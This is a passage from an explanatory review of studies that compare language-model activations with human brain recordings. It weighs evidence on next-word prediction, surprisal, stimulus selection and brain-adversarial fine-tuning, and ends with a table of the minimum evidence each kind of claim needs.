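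Brain activity before a word can correlate with that word's vector even if the brain hasn't predicted the word, because neighbouring words are related and the vector therefore contains information about the previous word. Suppose some neural activity reflects only the previous word, and the next word's vector has a correlation of 0.3 with that activity. The vector then explains 9% of the activity's variance. To show prediction, a study has to remove what the earlier words explain.

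Antonello and Huth's *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?* suggests a broader alternative, that language models predict brain responses because they learn a wide variety of useful linguistic features in training. Predicting the next word may be one good way to learn such features, but the brain could learn similar ones for other purposes. Using brain recordings from people who each listened to five hours of natural stories, Antonello and Huth found that models with better next-word prediction had higher brain scores. But other measures of a representation's usefulness explained the differences in brain scores at least as well.

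The lower brain scores of a model's last layers are a weaker argument against next-word prediction. These layers have to convert the model's representation into scores for particular tokens, and the brain might predict meanings or grammatical categories without computing such scores. Brain scores would also drop in the last layers if outlier dimensions dominated the variance there and the regression relied too heavily on those dimensions.

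In the reanalysis by Hadidi and colleagues, bidirectional models did about as well as models trained to predict the next word, despite having a different training objective. This favours an account based on general features over one based on next-word prediction.

Another approach tests the predictions themselves instead of the activations. A word's *surprisal* is

$$-\log p(\text{word} \mid \text{preceding text}),$$

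which is high when the model considered the word unlikely. If brain responses depend on how unexpected a word is, then surprisal from a better predictor might seem likely to fit them better. *Surprisal from Larger Transformer-based Language Models Predicts fMRI Data More Poorly* (2025) found the opposite in two fMRI datasets, as earlier studies had for reading times. In one version of the analysis, the decline was not statistically significant for Pereira2018.

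This shows that getting better at prediction can make a model less like a human reader. It doesn't refute predictive processing, because a large model may easily predict a rare name or technical term that a person would not. The brain may well predict words, but a model trained on next-word prediction could get a high brain score whether or not the brain does.

The timing of brain responses is another clue to computation. *Scaling and context steer LLMs along the same computational path* (2025) tested whether early layers match early brain responses and later layers match later ones, and reports that the two orders align more closely with larger models and longer contexts. A shared order is more specific than a high score, but many systems that build complex features from simple ones would have it, and any system that understands speech has to process raw sound before meaning.

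### Choosing sentences to change brain responses

An encoding model makes a stronger prediction when researchers use it to choose new stimuli. In *Driving and Suppressing the Human Language Network Using Large Language Models* (2024), Tuckute, Sathe and colleagues fitted a GPT-2-based encoding model to fMRI responses to 1,000 varied sentences. They then used the model to search for new sentences that it predicted would produce especially strong or weak responses in the brain's language areas. These sentences strongly raised or reduced responses in new participants, as predicted.

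This test is harder than predicting responses in held-out data because the search tends to select unusual sentences, where a regression is most likely to be wrong. The success with new people shows that the encoding model had not merely fitted individual quirks. Slow drifts in the scanner can't explain the result, since they would not depend on which sentences were selected using the model.

However, the researchers controlled the overall strength of the response, which is a single number per sentence. The same sentences can require the most processing in two systems that process them in different ways. The study also found that surprisal and well-formedness were major influences on response strength, so a much simpler predictor based on these two properties might have selected similar sentences.

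Such a comparison is especially worthwhile because Parra's random models came fairly close to the trained ones on the original 1,000 sentences. If random models could also be used to select sentences that strongly change brain responses, the success would be little evidence about what GPT-2 learned. The most informative sentences would be those for which GPT-2 and the simpler predictors predict different responses.

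### Training a model to predict the brain badly

Researchers can also change the model instead of the sentences. In *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (ICLR 2026), Merlin and Toneva tested how removing information that predicts brain activity affects a language model's linguistic abilities. They fine-tuned BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B using fMRI data from eight people who read a *Harry Potter* chapter and six who read stories from *The Moth Radio Hour*.

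One part of the training loss preserved the model's ability to predict words. For the other part, the researchers attached a small output module, or head, that learned to predict the fMRI recordings, and reversed its training signal before passing it back to the language model. The head therefore got better at finding information about the recordings, while the language model learned to make that information harder to find. A control model went through the same procedure with the fMRI images shuffled so that they no longer matched the text.

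Merlin and Toneva compared the models only for participants where the procedure had worked, meaning that brain prediction fell significantly and word prediction did not differ significantly. For BERT on *Harry Potter*, six of the eight participants met these criteria. Merlin and Toneva then tested what the models encoded about syntax, meaning, reasoning and other aspects of language, using more than 200 datasets.

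Overall, the models trained to be bad at predicting the brain did significantly worse than the controls. The difference was also significant for BERT and Llama individually. For GPT-2, it fell just short of significance on *Harry Potter* ($p = 0.055$) and was inconsistent on the Moth stories, where the procedure had removed less brain-related information. Average performance was below that of the controls in all five areas of language, but none of these differences was significant after correction for multiple tests.

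The researchers conclude that brain alignment is necessary for linguistic competence, but the evidence better supports the narrower conclusion that information that helps predict brain activity overlaps with information about language that probes can read. The language tests were probes trained on the models' representations, so they measured what information could be read from those representations, not whether the models used it. The models could also still predict words about as well as the controls.

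The control may also have disturbed the model too little. Shuffled fMRI images have no consistent relation to the text, so the head has little to learn and its reversed signal has no stable target. The real images do have such a relation, and removing it may disturb the model more. A stricter control would remove equally predictable information of another kind, such as word length. If that impaired performance on the language tests just as much, the damage would come from removing information in general.

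Merlin and Toneva also fine-tuned models to predict brain recordings better. These models outperformed the controls in every setting, but did not always outperform the original models. Training on brain recordings may therefore offset some of the harm that fine-tuning does, without improving on the original models.

### What each claim requires

Zhang, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistics and Human Brain*, argue that claims about mechanisms need behavioural, temporal, causal and biological evidence in addition to good predictions. The studies above suggest a minimum for each kind of claim:

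| Claim | Minimum evidence | Usual failure |
|---|---|---|
| Activations predict brain responses to new language | Contiguous splits or a held-out story, with results for each participant | Text from the same passage appears in both the training and test data |
| A trained model predicts better than simpler explanations | A combined regression with position, word rate, word vectors and an untrained copy | The only baseline is one that any text model would beat |
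| Larger models are more brain-like | Models trained on the same text, with a correction for vector length that doesn't penalise large models | Longer vectors raise the score by themselves |
| One kind of information drives the score | Altered text or variance partitioning, repeated after giving weak features their own penalty | A weakly represented feature looks irrelevant, or a correlated one gets the credit |
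| The brain and the model organise information alike | A match across recording sites that beats controls, on data where one brain recording can match another | Both systems share one strong feature |
| The brain predicts upcoming words | Activity before a word that earlier words don't explain, or a comparison of training objectives with equally useful features | Researchers infer the brain's goal from the model's training objective |
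| Information that predicts the brain matters to the model | Removing it impairs the model's output more than removing equally predictable information of another kind | The control has nothing to remove, or the test only measures what probes can read |
| The brain and the model compute in the same way | Stimuli for which rival accounts predict different responses, and interventions on the proposed steps | A high brain score or a successful choice of stimuli counts as proof of a mechanism |
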